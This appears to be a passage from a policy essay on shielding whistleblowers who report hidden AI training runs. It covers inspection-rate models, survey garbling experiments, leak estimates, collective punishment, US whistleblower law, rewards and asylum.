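The inspectorate also has to make violations unprofitable. If the insider reports, the company's expected loss of 10σ₁ must be at least its gain of 5, so σ₁ must be at least 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 9.69 gives σ₀ ≈ 0.052. The best policy is to inspect after half of all accusations and after about 5% of reports that all is well. The table applies the same formulas to other policies.

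| Inspections after "all is well" | Inspections after an accusation | λ | Company's gain from violating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No limit | 5.0 | Violation, insider silent |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 4.1 | Violation, insider silent |
| 5.16% | 25% | 4.8 | 2.5 | Violation, insider reports it |
| 5.16% | 100% | 19.4 | 0.2 | Violation, insider silent |
| 5.16% | 50% | 9.7 | 0 | No violation |
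| 5.4% | 100% | 18.5 | Below 0 | No violation |

Surprisingly, the fourth row shows that a violation becomes profitable again if the inspectorate keeps the right rate of unprompted visits but follows up every accusation instead of half of them. The last row suggests that this matters little in practice, because raising unprompted inspections from 5.16% to 5.4% lets the inspectorate investigate every accusation and still deter the company. An AI inspectorate would probably prefer that, since it would struggle to explain to its member states why it had ignored a credible report of an illegal training run. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest always acting on accusations when ignoring them would make a government look complicit.

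The result is much more sensitive to how much the company loses by retaliating. If it lost 2r instead of 20r by punishing the insider, the critical ratio would fall to about 2.3, and the inspectorate would have to inspect after 22% of good reports. A company that has to justify a dismissal in court may resemble the 20r case, but a state that can detain an engineer without explanation is closer to the 2r case. The method also fails if a violation is worth more than an inspection can take away. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive lead over its rivals might go ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

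#### Silence as evidence

When an inspectorate receives no accusations, either nobody is violating the agreement or the insiders are too frightened to report violations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the number of accusations under a single policy is consistent with any number of violations.

They show that an inspectorate can learn about violations by changing its policy. If it raises σ₀ and σ₁ in the same proportion, λ and the pressure on each insider stay the same, so any change in accusations must come from a change in companies' behavior. For example, if insiders accuse 30% of companies at first and 10% after both rates double, at least 20% of all companies must have stopped violating the agreement. The economists advise an authority to lower λ until people start to complain, and then to raise both rates together until complaints fall.

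The method needs many companies because it compares averages across a large population. It might work for thousands of small data centers, but it would be of little use for the handful of developers that could train the most advanced models.

### What the accused can infer from an inspection

An inspection gives the company a strong clue even under the best policy in the example. Suppose the head of security thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has reported the project, and then inspectors arrive. By Bayes' rule, odds of 1:9 become 9.69:9, so his estimate rises to about 52%. If the inspectorate followed up every accusation and made unprompted visits 5.4% of the time, his estimate would rise to 67%. If it visited only after accusations, he would be certain that somebody had reported the project.

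The 52% is the probability that anybody reported, so the danger to each person also depends on the size of the team. If eight people know about the project and the head of security suspects them equally, he would put the chance that any one of them is the source at 6.5%, compared with 12.5% if he were certain that one of them had talked. If the inspectors ask about the faulty switches, which only three people knew about, the figure for each of those three would be at least 17%. It would probably be much higher, since inspectors on an unprompted visit would have no reason to ask about switches.

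The cover therefore depends on inspectors behaving the same way whether or not a report prompted the visit. Suppose they ask to see a particular room in half of the visits prompted by a report but only one in twenty of the others. That request has a likelihood ratio of 10. Combined with the visit itself, it raises the head of security's suspicion from 10% to about 92%. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by using one checklist for all visits and not telling the inspectors why it chose the site. The checklist would then have to be thorough enough to find a violation the inspectors did not know to look for.

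Repeated visits also weaken the cover. Baker and colleagues suggest that after an ambiguous finding, an inspectorate could temporarily select sites, chips or staff for random checks more often. This resembles the model's policy of inspecting with a probability of 50%. If a report raised the chance of a visit from 5.16% to 50% in two successive periods and inspectors came both times, the ratios would multiply, and suspicion would rise from 10% to 91%.

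Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend the model to several informants, with an inspection rate that rises with the number of accusations or jumps at a threshold. A company that benefits from breaking the rules can still silence all of them without losing anything if σ₀ is zero. They note that an accused party can punish a whole group, for instance by denying a community public services. A head of security could similarly warn eight engineers that they will all lose their jobs if inspectors come. He would not need to know who had talked, but he would lose his whole team whenever inspectors visited his site at random.

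### Two cases in which unprompted checks came before more complaints

Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of public companies in the UK, investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then also began examining 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that the person best placed to complain about a company's accounts is often its own auditor, whom the company would have suspected at once under the old policy. They call the case only suggestive, because European countries were also unifying their accounting standards at the time.

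A lottery in Brazil provides better evidence. The federal government chose municipalities at random and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of being chosen in any one lottery. Over a mayor's whole term, the chance was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

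In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Muço (2019) compared the dates of these audits with complaints to the audit agency. As soon as the government announced an audit, the likelihood of someone in the municipality filing a complaint rose to three to four times its earlier average. In the three months after an announcement, the likelihood rose by about 2 percentage points in the least corrupt third of municipalities and about 5 points in the most corrupt third.

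Muço offers two explanations, that the audit gave people plausible deniability and that it gave them a better chance of being heard, but the data do not separate them. Anonymous complaints also increased, which suggests that deniability was not the whole reason, since people who withheld their names needed it less. But they may still have needed some, because in a small town, as in a small team, the content of a complaint can identify its author.

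The timing in Brazil gave complainants better cover than the model does. Somebody who complains after the government has announced an audit cannot have caused it, so the auditors' arrival is no evidence against her. An AI inspectorate could do the same by announcing a random visit to a declared data center and then inviting reports from the staff there. But the company would have time to hide a violation before the inspectors came, and the program running on a cluster is easier to change than municipal accounts for past years.

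### Garbled answers

An inspectorate may struggle to convince people that it really makes random visits or sometimes ignores accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest adding the randomness when the inspectorate records a message. The insider privately chooses between two lotteries. One produces the instruction "inspect" with probability σ₁, the other with probability σ₀. The inspectorate sees only the result and follows it, so it cannot reveal which lottery she chose.

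Hard garbling applies this idea to surveys. The system records every "yes" as a "yes", but it also turns a random share π of the "no" answers into "yes". Nobody who reads the records can tell whether a particular "yes" is real. The researchers can still estimate how many people meant it:

share who said yes = (recorded share − π)/(1 − π)

Suppose 1,000 people answer, π is 20%, and the system records 240 answers as "yes". The estimate is (0.24 − 0.20)/0.80, or 5%. By that estimate, 50 people said "yes", and the system changed 190 of the other 950 answers to "yes". If the records leaked, the probability that any one recorded "yes" was real would be 50/240, or 21%.

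An older method, randomized response, leaves the randomness to the person answering. She rolls a die that the interviewer cannot see, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. This protects her only if other people follow the instructions. Someone who has nothing to report and fears her employer can say "no" whatever the die shows. If everyone with nothing to report does that, every "yes" comes from someone who means it and is as dangerous as in an ordinary survey. Under hard garbling, the system produces false "yes" answers even if everyone says "no".

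Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested the two methods in laboratory experiments. Their theory predicted that randomized response would do no better than asking directly. Hard garbling did outperform direct questions, but randomized response also worked better than predicted. In further experiments, participants who could learn from other people's experience gradually came to behave as the theory predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) concluded that organizations cannot rely on randomized response as a regular tool, because staff would have time to learn how to defeat it.

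Randomized response has one advantage over hard garbling for an insider. She controls the die, so she doesn't have to trust whoever runs the system to garble the answers as promised.

### A test in Bangladeshi garment factories

The best field evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether the workers' direct supervisors had threatened or harassed them in the past year. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the system changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this before asking. The researchers analyzed 2,143 interviews after dropping those of an interviewer who had not followed the recording procedure and one with a worker under 18.

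| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

These are increases in what workers said, after the researchers used the formula above to remove the false "yes" answers. Each was between 4 and 5 percentage points.

Garbling is complicated to explain, so some of the new reports might have come from confusion. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one question about it wrong. Boudreau and colleagues repeated the analysis with all of those workers' answers set to "no", and the effects remained large. They also asked everybody a sensitive question about leave requests, this time without garbling the answers. The two groups answered similarly, which suggests that garbling itself increased reporting, rather than a general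 feeling that the survey was safe.

The survey also tested a remedy closer to leaving out details, in which interviewers did not ask some workers which production team they belonged to or who supervised them. This had no statistically significant effect. Reports of physical harassment rose by almost 3 percentage points, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers had obtained the phone numbers from the company's personnel department, so workers may have assumed the caller already knew who they were. An AI engineer may likewise see little point in an unsigned form if she expects her employer to work out who filled it in.

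Victims were often the only ones in their team. When one worker reported physical harassment, the probability that at least one teammate also did was 14%. It was 17% for threats and 8% for sexual harassment. The survey covered an average of seven workers per team, but full teams had at least 15 members, so some victims who appeared to be the only ones probably were not. The figures still support the earlier objection to escrows that wait for a second accuser.

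A follow-up trial will test how much garbling people need. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, planned to survey 5,377 workers between December 2025 and February 2026, comparing direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%. They also planned to ask workers about fatal accidents, which can be checked against newspaper articles, to see whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen. According to the plan, two smaller studies had already reproduced the main effect. Boudreau's registry entry for the trial (2026), last updated in January 2026, contains no results.

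#### Garbling in a team of eight

The garment survey could recover accurate averages because it covered more than 2,000 people. Garbling makes it much harder for an inspectorate to learn about a single site where it interviews eight people. At a garbling rate of 20%, the chance of at least one recorded "yes" is 83% even if there is nothing to report, so the inspectorate would learn almost nothing from seeing one.

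A lower rate would be more useful. At 1%, an innocent site with eight staff has a 7.7% chance of producing at least one "yes". If the inspectorate visited every such site, λ would be about 13, fairly close to the best ratio in the numerical example. The head of security's suspicion would rise from 10% to 59% when inspectors came.

This assumes that he sees only the visit. If he obtained the individual answers, there would be a 93% chance that the source was the only person recorded as a "yes". If the system changed each "no" to a "yes" with a 20% chance, that figure would still be 21%, and he could rule out everybody recorded as a "no", because the system never changes a "yes" to a "no". An inspectorate that garbled answers from very small teams would therefore do well to delete them as soon as it had decided whether to inspect.

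### Sending the whole staff to the inspectorate

Group visits to an inspectorate building, which Baker and colleagues propose, would also give sources cover. The agreement would require the company to send its relevant employees at regular intervals, perhaps to an office near its own. Every visit should last the same amount of time, because keeping sources longer would give them away.

Routine interviews resemble Chaum's requirement that every participant send the same number of messages to a mix. The employer can question people afterward, but each can say they reported nothing.

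Staff could also use the visits to check what the company has declared about their work, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Each engineer would read the declarations on a computer while a representative from the company and another from the inspectorate supervised her without being able to see the screen.

For a company with 1,000 relevant employees, 15-minute visits would take 250 hours per round. One interviewer could complete a round every quarter using about half of each working day. Baker and colleagues accept that sending everyone is impractical for the largest suppliers, and would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant staff. They also suggest that employees who are not closely watched rely on Tor or similar tools.

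The inspectorate should also wait until the whole team has visited before it acts. If the eight engineers visited on different days and inspectors arrived at the warehouse after only three had visited, the head of security could rule out the other five. With quarterly visits, however, a source might wait up to three months for her turn, which is far too long for a run like the one in the warehouse.

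A company that is hiding a project could get around the visits by leaving the project's staff off the list. Baker and colleagues would check the list against publications and social media, test whether people have the knowledge their supposed jobs require, and compare the number of employees with what is normal for such work. They add that if the company sends impostors or an incomplete group, the people it does send could report the deception. That would work if the missing engineers' former colleagues wondered where they had gone, but not if the company had hired eight people from outside through a separate firm and nobody at its main office had ever met them.

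### Declared data centers and secret addresses

Random inspections cover a tip much better when inspectors already know about the site. Suppose an agreement covers 500 declared data centers and inspectors visit a random 26 of them (5.2%) every two weeks, so each site gets one or two visits a year on average. An engineer who reports a secret run on one of these clusters does not have to supply an address, and the visit that follows looks like dozens of others. By the earlier estimate, 5 to 50 people might be able to report such a run, so her colleagues and the random visits would both give her some cover.

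A visit to the warehouse that the company describes as cold storage is very different. Nobody has published a test of random inspections in such a setting, so the comparison below is inferred from the model using invented numbers. It assumes 20 random visits to undeclared buildings every two weeks and a 10% suspicion beforehand that somebody had reported the site.

| Site | Chance of a visit without a report | Chance of a visit after a report | λ | Suspicion after a visit |
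|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data center | 5.2% | 50% | 9.7 | 52% |
| One of 2,000 undeclared buildings with a large power supply | 1% | 100% | 100 | 92% |
| One of 100,000 ordinary warehouses | 0.02% | 100% | 5,000 | 99.8% |

The draft treaty would provide even less cover, because a challenge inspection requires credible information. The warehouse's owner would know that something specific had prompted the inspection.

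In the model, other possible leads, such as chip sales records, protect a source in the same way as random visits, because they could also explain why inspectors came. If the head of security thinks it quite likely that customs officials noticed the chip shipment, he has less reason to suspect his engineers. If the inspectorate finds such evidence while checking a tip, it could mention only that evidence when it asks for access. This would protect the source best if the company had been careless about hiding the project. If it had bought the chips through intermediaries and disguised the building's power use, a tip from one of the eight people inside would be the most plausible explanation.

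An agreement could also permit random visits to undeclared buildings, but many would be needed. To bring λ down to 9.7 for the 2,000 buildings with large power supplies while still acting on every report, inspectors would have to visit about 200 of them every two weeks, which is more than 5,000 visits a year. Even then, the head of security would think it slightly more likely than not that one of his eight people had talked.

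## Whether insiders who can be identified still report

An engineer in a team of eight has to expect that her employer may work out who reported the project, even if inspectors also make random visits. Whether anyone reports anyway depends partly on the size of the team, because a small team has fewer people who could report and each of them is easier to identify.

The first effect is simple arithmetic. If each of n people has an independent 5% chance of reporting a hidden project, the chance that at least one of them does is

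1 − 0.95^n

which is 23% for five people and 92% for fifty.

The second effect is that the 5% probability of reporting falls in smaller teams, because someone who shares a secret with four colleagues is more likely to be exposed than someone who shares it with 49. The table below assumes that a person who ran no risk of exposure would report with a probability of 5%, and that this probability halves with every ten percentage points of risk. In a team of n people, the risk is one in n, the chance that a single random accusation is right.

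| People who know | Risk of exposure | Chance that each reports | At least one report if risk deters nobody | At least one report if risk deters people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.3% | 23% | 6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.1% | 34% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 64% | 51% |
| 50 | 2% | 4.4% | 92% | 89% |

Cutting the team from fifty people to five makes a report four times less likely if only headcount matters, and about fifteen times less likely if fear of being identified matters too. The halving rate is made up, and people differ in how they respond to risk. If the only insiders who report are those who would do so at any risk, fear has no effect and the fourth column gives the right figures.

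### Estimates of how often insiders leak

The 5% is also invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real rate, in order to show that a faked moon landing, for instance, would have needed too many people to keep quiet. In the model, p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

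L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
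| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. For the eight people in the warehouse over 90 days, the formula gives a chance of exposure of about 1 in 120,000 at the lowest rate and 1 in 2,000 at the highest. If those rates were realistic, an inspectorate could not expect to hear from a team that small.

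These leak estimates are probably too low. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew. Grimes concedes that far fewer than 30,000 staff would have known about PRISM, but says he chose high headcounts deliberately because they overstate how well conspirators keep secrets. That is sensible for debunking a hoax, but an inspectorate needs a realistic rate. Only 28 FBI agents did the discredited hair analysis at the center of the third scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 in the formula raises the leak rate to about 1 in 230 per person per year, and the chance of a leak from the warehouse to just under 1%.

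On the other hand, Hagen also objects that a sample made up entirely of exposed scandals may overstate how often people talk, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy they exposed, and answers that they did at least work for the institutions concerned. Dentith's point still matters for a hidden AI project. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, only 20 to 33% of the whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing. Everyone who knows about the training run in the warehouse helps to operate it, so the project may lack the kind of person who most often reports.

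The mathematics has weaknesses too. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment by nmrqip (2016), pointed out that for groups that shrink over time, the model shows the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become hidden again. Grimes accepted the point, and the results for groups of constant size are unaffected. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time instead. For a small group, the risk then depends on the number of person-years. Eight people for 90 days comes to about two person-years, compared with 180,000 in the PRISM case. Both versions also cap the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. The chance of a leak within 90 days therefore can't exceed 22%, which makes the formula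 unsuitable for a site with thousands of insiders.

Exposure may also come too late. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who observed that many conspiracies need to stay secret only for a while to succeed. A training run is a good example.

None of this gives a usable figure for an AI agreement. The people in Grimes's three cases had no inspectorate asking them for reports and offering to protect them. Grimes also keeps p the same whether five people or 5,000 know the secret, although the table at the start of this section suggests that p should depend on how many people know.

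### Leaving it to somebody else

A large group can also make each member less likely to act, because each can hope that another will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Game theorists study a simple version known as the volunteer's dilemma. Every insider gains b if somebody reports, and anyone who reports pays a cost c. If all n insiders are equally likely to report and none could do better by behaving differently, the chance that nobody reports is

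(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

Suppose the expected harm to a source from reporting (c) is half the benefit of a report (b). Somebody then reports 75% of the time in a group of two, 58% in a group of five and 51% in a group of fifty, so a report becomes less likely as the group grows. These figures hold c constant, but c falls as a source's cover improves. If c is half of b in a group of five and shrinks in proportion to the risk of exposure, it is 5% of b in a group of fifty. The chance of a report is then 58% in the group of five and 95% in the group of fifty. In a group of two, c exceeds b and nobody reports. With these numbers, better cover affects the chance of a report far more than the temptation to leave reporting to others does.

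People do not always behave as the model predicts. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested how people behave in a laboratory game in which one player divides a pot of money among several others, who can reject an offer that seems unfair. Some of these players, the insiders, know how large the pot is, and the outsiders do not. If the pot is small, an outsider may reject a fair offer because it looks stingy, so an insider protects her own share by revealing the size of the pot. If the pot is large, she gains nothing by revealing it, so she would speak only out of concern for the outsiders.

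According to the working-paper version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, insiders who stood to gain money did not leave the reporting to others, even though they could have earned more that way. When altruism was the only motive, the presence of other insiders severely reduced whistleblowing. Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) conclude that policymakers should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and need not otherwise worry about free riding among insiders.

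The experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in an AI project, because laboratory players risk small sums and an engineer may risk prison. It does suggest that rewards would help more at large sites than in small teams. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have moral motives, and only 27% had a financial one. If AI engineers are similar, many potential sources at a site with hundreds of insiders would be the kind who wait for somebody else to report, and a reward might change that. In a team of five, there are few people to wait for, and fear is probably the bigger obstacle.

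Compartmentation can both discourage an engineer from reporting and make her easier to identify if she does. She may leave the report to others if she thinks many people know the secret, but her cover depends on how many the investigator thinks know. Suppose she believes that forty people have heard about the run when only three have, herself included. She may stay silent because she is sure someone else will speak, and if she does report, she has only two people to hide among.

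### Punishing the whole team

If only five people could have written a report, anonymity protects none of them from an investigator who is willing to punish all five. Their only protection is that the project needs them. The rest of this argument is inference, since it has not been tested under any AI agreement.

Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A violator who jails five of them on suspicion has to find five trusted replacements with the right skills, and in the middle of a 90-day run he may not have time. If he punishes the whole team, he could lose the model he broke the agreement to get. Automation reduces that risk, because a project run mostly by AI agents can more easily survive the loss of its engineers.

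Punishing all five team members also does the violator less harm once inspectors have found the warehouse and shut it down, because he no longer needs them for that project. Only the need to recruit for another project might then restrain him, since engineers who have seen five colleagues jailed for one person's report will be reluctant to join, though this matters little to a state that can conscript its engineers.

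A threat against everyone can also backfire. Suppose that all five will suffer a punishment D if inspectors come. An engineer who reports escapes it only if the inspectorate manages to protect her, which happens with probability s. An engineer who stays silent still suffers it if a colleague reports, which happens with probability r. Reporting therefore adds an expected loss of

(1 − s)D − rD = (1 − s − r)D

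If there is no protection and a 10% chance that a colleague will talk, reporting adds 90% of D. If protection works half the time and there is a 30% chance that a colleague will talk, it adds only 20%. Once the chance that protection works (s) and the chance that a colleague will talk (r) add up to more than 1, staying silent is more dangerous than reporting. Collective punishment works best when each member is sure that the others will keep quiet, so a violator has good reason to make the five members watch one another.

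The risk to colleagues can keep even people who do not fear for themselves from reporting. An engineer who would accept prison may still not report if doing so would send four colleagues to prison too.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

In the cases that Beri and Baker collected, insiders usually reported under their own names. Retaliation followed in 57 to 67% of the cases, a range that reflects three unclear ones. The most common forms were harassment, in 27 to 37% of cases, and unjust dismissal, in 20 to 30%. Four whistleblowers (13%) received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17 to 30%.

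All four people who sought anonymity (again 13%) had it at first. The authorities then identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, and a third seems to have let reporters name him. Only the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of files about offshore companies, remained unknown, and it is unclear whether that person was an insider. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

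Someone who reported anonymously and stayed hidden is unlikely to be on a list of notable whistleblowers, so these figures don't show that insiders rarely want anonymity. Beri and Baker think this bias and the effects of stress best explain the low figure. They also mention that some people may choose publicity for protection, because retaliation against a well-known whistleblower is easier to see. That could work for an engineer whose employer cares about its reputation or about a judge's opinion, but much less well for one whose government controls the press.

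At least 43% of these whistleblowers reported even though fear of retaliation discouraged them. But the sample leaves out people who stayed quiet because of that fear, so it cannot show how steeply reporting falls as the risk of exposure rises.

Most of the whistleblowers also worked in organizations far larger than a hidden team. The median organization had about 38,000 employees, and between 57 and 73% had more than 10,000. The whistleblowers did not necessarily have thousands of people to hide among, because at least a third of them were executives, who may have shared what they knew with very few others. But a large employer usually has a legal department, an audit committee or a distant manager who is not involved in the wrongdoing, and half of these whistleblowers first reported to someone inside. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), a journalist who has worked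 with many whistleblowers recalls that almost all of them had tried an official internal channel before coming to the press.

Complaining to managers is ordinarily a reasonable first step, but it would be a serious mistake in the warehouse, where the managers ordered the violation. If an engineer complained to them in March and inspectors arrived in April, the managers would suspect that engineer first.

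### When the employer answers to courts

A source's expected harm is the chance that her employer identifies her, multiplied by the harm the employer can then do to her. Most of the methods in earlier sections lower the chance of identification. In a team of five under equal suspicion, that chance cannot fall below 20% once the investigator is sure that one of them reported. Only limits on what the employer can do to her will reduce her expected harm further.

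The law can limit what a company does to an insider it has identified. Leaving before reporting is a weaker protection, even though an employer can't dismiss someone who has already left. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the agreements. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that this didn't change the law, and another company could demand the same terms. Courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet.

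#### United States and California law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that the law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports that someone has broken the law. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot name a law the company has broken may therefore have no protection.

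A federal bill would fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect AI staff who report such dangers to the government or within the company. It would also void contracts that waive these rights. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay. In June 2026, Legisletter still listed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee in May 2025. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described these protections as proposed law.

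California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, protects some AI staff who report safety risks, but the risk must be "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Transformer notes that the law also defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law may not cover a technician who replaces broken chips. Federal legislation might leave these state rules in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

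An international agreement would make much of the argument about danger unnecessary. If Congress wrote the draft treaty's limits into national law, 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would be illegal, and an engineer who reported them would be reporting a crime or a regulatory offense, so existing state laws could cover her more easily. But Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill protects warnings about danger only if they go to appropriate government officials or to someone inside the company, and an international inspectorate is neither. The law implementing the agreement would therefore have to name the inspectorate as a lawful recipient.

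Even a good law helps only if the employee can prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An anonymous source who sues must also reveal that she wrote the report and persuade a court that her employer suspected her. A tiny team may make that suspicion easier to prove. If only three people knew about the faulty switches and the company dismissed one of them a week after inspectors asked about switches, a judge could easily infer that the dismissal was retaliation.

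#### Rewards, fines and orders

Money can compensate insiders for some of the harm the law fails to prevent. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. By Bullock and Arnold's figures, it has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people, an average of about $5 million. If an AI company paid a $100 million fine, the same percentages would give the source $10 million to $30 million. But she might get nothing. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people. If the source had a 10% chance of success, the expected value of her award would be $1 million to $3 million, which is close to what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

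Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does, unless the fines are high enough to make up the difference. They would keep the award below the fine, since otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. They consider the evidence mixed on whether payment weakens people's moral motives, but expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. They also address the worry that rewards attract false reports, arguing that the concern should be how often those reports succeed, and that an inspectorate can check for itself whether a warehouse contains chips.

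In experiments reported in *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for insiders who stayed silent, and even simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct. Scher describes how the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, gave a similar command in 1973, ordering all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. A fine for silence would be easier to enforce in a small team than in a large one, because a project's access records show exactly who knew. But it would be harsh on an engineer whose employer had threatened her, so an agreement would need an exception for people under duress.

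### When the accused is a state

A government that hides a training run can ignore a court order to reinstate an engineer, and judges may be afraid to issue one. It may also refuse to pay fines, so rewards could not be paid as a percentage of them. The inspectorate would need its own reward fund, though a reward would be of little use to an insider in prison.

The most valuable protection is then to move the source beyond the state's reach. Scher proposes guarantees of asylum that extend to a whistleblower's family. Including the family matters because a state that cannot reach the source may still be able to arrest her brother, though any list of relatives will leave someone out. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which exist for informants and witnesses, and place people who receive violent threats in witness protection.

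For asylum to work, the source and her family would also have to be abroad before the inspectorate asked for access. Under the draft treaty, the accused state gets up to 24 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, which is long enough to close the border to eight engineers. If she goes on holiday with her children and doesn't come back, the head of security will know who reported as soon as inspectors arrive, but that matters much less once he can't harm her. Because asylum protects her in place of anonymity, she can then give the inspectorate her name, her full account and the detail about the switches.

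It does nothing for the seven colleagues who stay behind, and a state that punishes whole teams may punish them more severely because the source has escaped. A willing country could offer to take in the whole team and their families, since eight engineers with three relatives each make only 32 people. For a site where 500 people knew the secret, the same offer would have to cover 2,000. But getting even 32 people out without warning the state would be very hard, so the offer might help only those who were already abroad or could escape later.

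It is also unclear which countries would give these insiders asylum. The United States and China would lead the draft agreement and hope to bring in nearly every other country. An engineer from one of the two might find shelter in the other, but her own country would probably see her as a defector, and she might see herself as one too. She might prefer a smaller state, but that state would have to resist pressure from a superpower. A promise of asylum is worth much more if specific countries have made it in writing before anyone needs it.

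Some violations fall between these two situations. A company may hide a project with its government's quiet approval, in a country whose courts work normally in every other case. An engineer can't easily tell whether the government has approved the project. If police or intelligence officers guard the building, or if managers seem unworried about inspectors, she should plan as if she were reporting the state itself.

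### What to tell a source before she reports

An inspectorate knows more than most engineers about how investigators trace a report, but it has a reason not to tell them. Under the assumptions in the first table, an engineer in a team of five who believes encryption hides her completely has a 5% chance of reporting. If she knows the risk of exposure is 20%, the chance drops to 1.3%. If the inspectorate warned engineers of this risk, it could therefore lose about three out of four reports from teams of that size.

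It should give the advice anyway, because the source bears the consequences and can't weigh a risk that nobody has told her about. There is also a practical reason. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as fairly tight-knit, so if an employer caught someone who had trusted the "anonymous" channel, the news would spread quickly among the people the inspectorate most wants to hear from.

The inspectorate can't tell an insider her exact risk of being identified, because it can't see the investigator's list, but it can give her an estimate. If nothing sets her apart, the risk is roughly one divided by the number of people who know everything in her report. It is much higher if she already attracts suspicion.

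 She also needs to know that these odds describe only the employer's first guess. An employer willing to punish everyone doesn't have to guess.

The advice should also cover what happens after an insider is identified, including which countries would admit her, whether her parents count as family, and how long the arrangements take. It should explain what the inspectorate will do with her report, since at least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on theirs. A warning not to raise the matter with a manager first may be the most useful part for many engineers.

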